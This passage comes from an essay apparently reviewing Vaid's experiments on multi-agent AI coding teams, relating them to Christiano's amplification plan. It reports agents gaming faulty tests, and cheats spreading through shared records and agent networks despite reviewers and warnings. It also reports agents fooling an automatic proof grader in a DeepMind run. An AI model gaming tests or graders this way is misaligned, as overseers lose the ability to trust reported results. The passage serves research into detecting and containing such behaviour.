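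The rows come from different experiments, so only neighbouring rows are closely comparable. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and other agents imitated it. An honest agent's warning worked well when the cheat carried no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated despite the same warning after the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that could each see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

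This is direct evidence that the way an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. It also shows why the voting calculation's assumption of independence is fragile. One visible cheat raised the failure rate from a few per cent to above 90%, and three votes from agents who had all seen it would be worth little more than one.

Vaid's study is a weaker test of Christiano's plan. No person coordinated the agents, nobody had trained them by amplification, and a model that cheats 7% of the time when alone isn't the safe starting point that the induction requires. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In amplification, separate copies also answer separate questions and don't normally see each other's work. One of Vaid's experiments suggests this separation would help. When a fresh agent took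 over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if not, so most of the effect had disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem.

Agents that share less learn less from each other's discoveries, but sharing can also spread cheating. According to tbreak, a technology site, Google DeepMind researchers ran a group of AI agents on mathematical proofs with a shared library of results. The agents solved 37 problems properly before one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and helped the agents clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, and some audited the false proofs or warned the others, but they had no way to stop the cheating. In a different case, agents picked up bad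 behaviour from a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that they may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

All of Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the experiments left out distillation, in which the team's output becomes the next model's training data. Distillation could spread a cheat beyond the agents that read it in a shared record to every copy of the next model. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment in this way. Researchers could answer part of this question by training one model on such a team's work, including the cheats that the reviewer missed, and another on the same work with those cheats removed, then testing each model alone on new problems.
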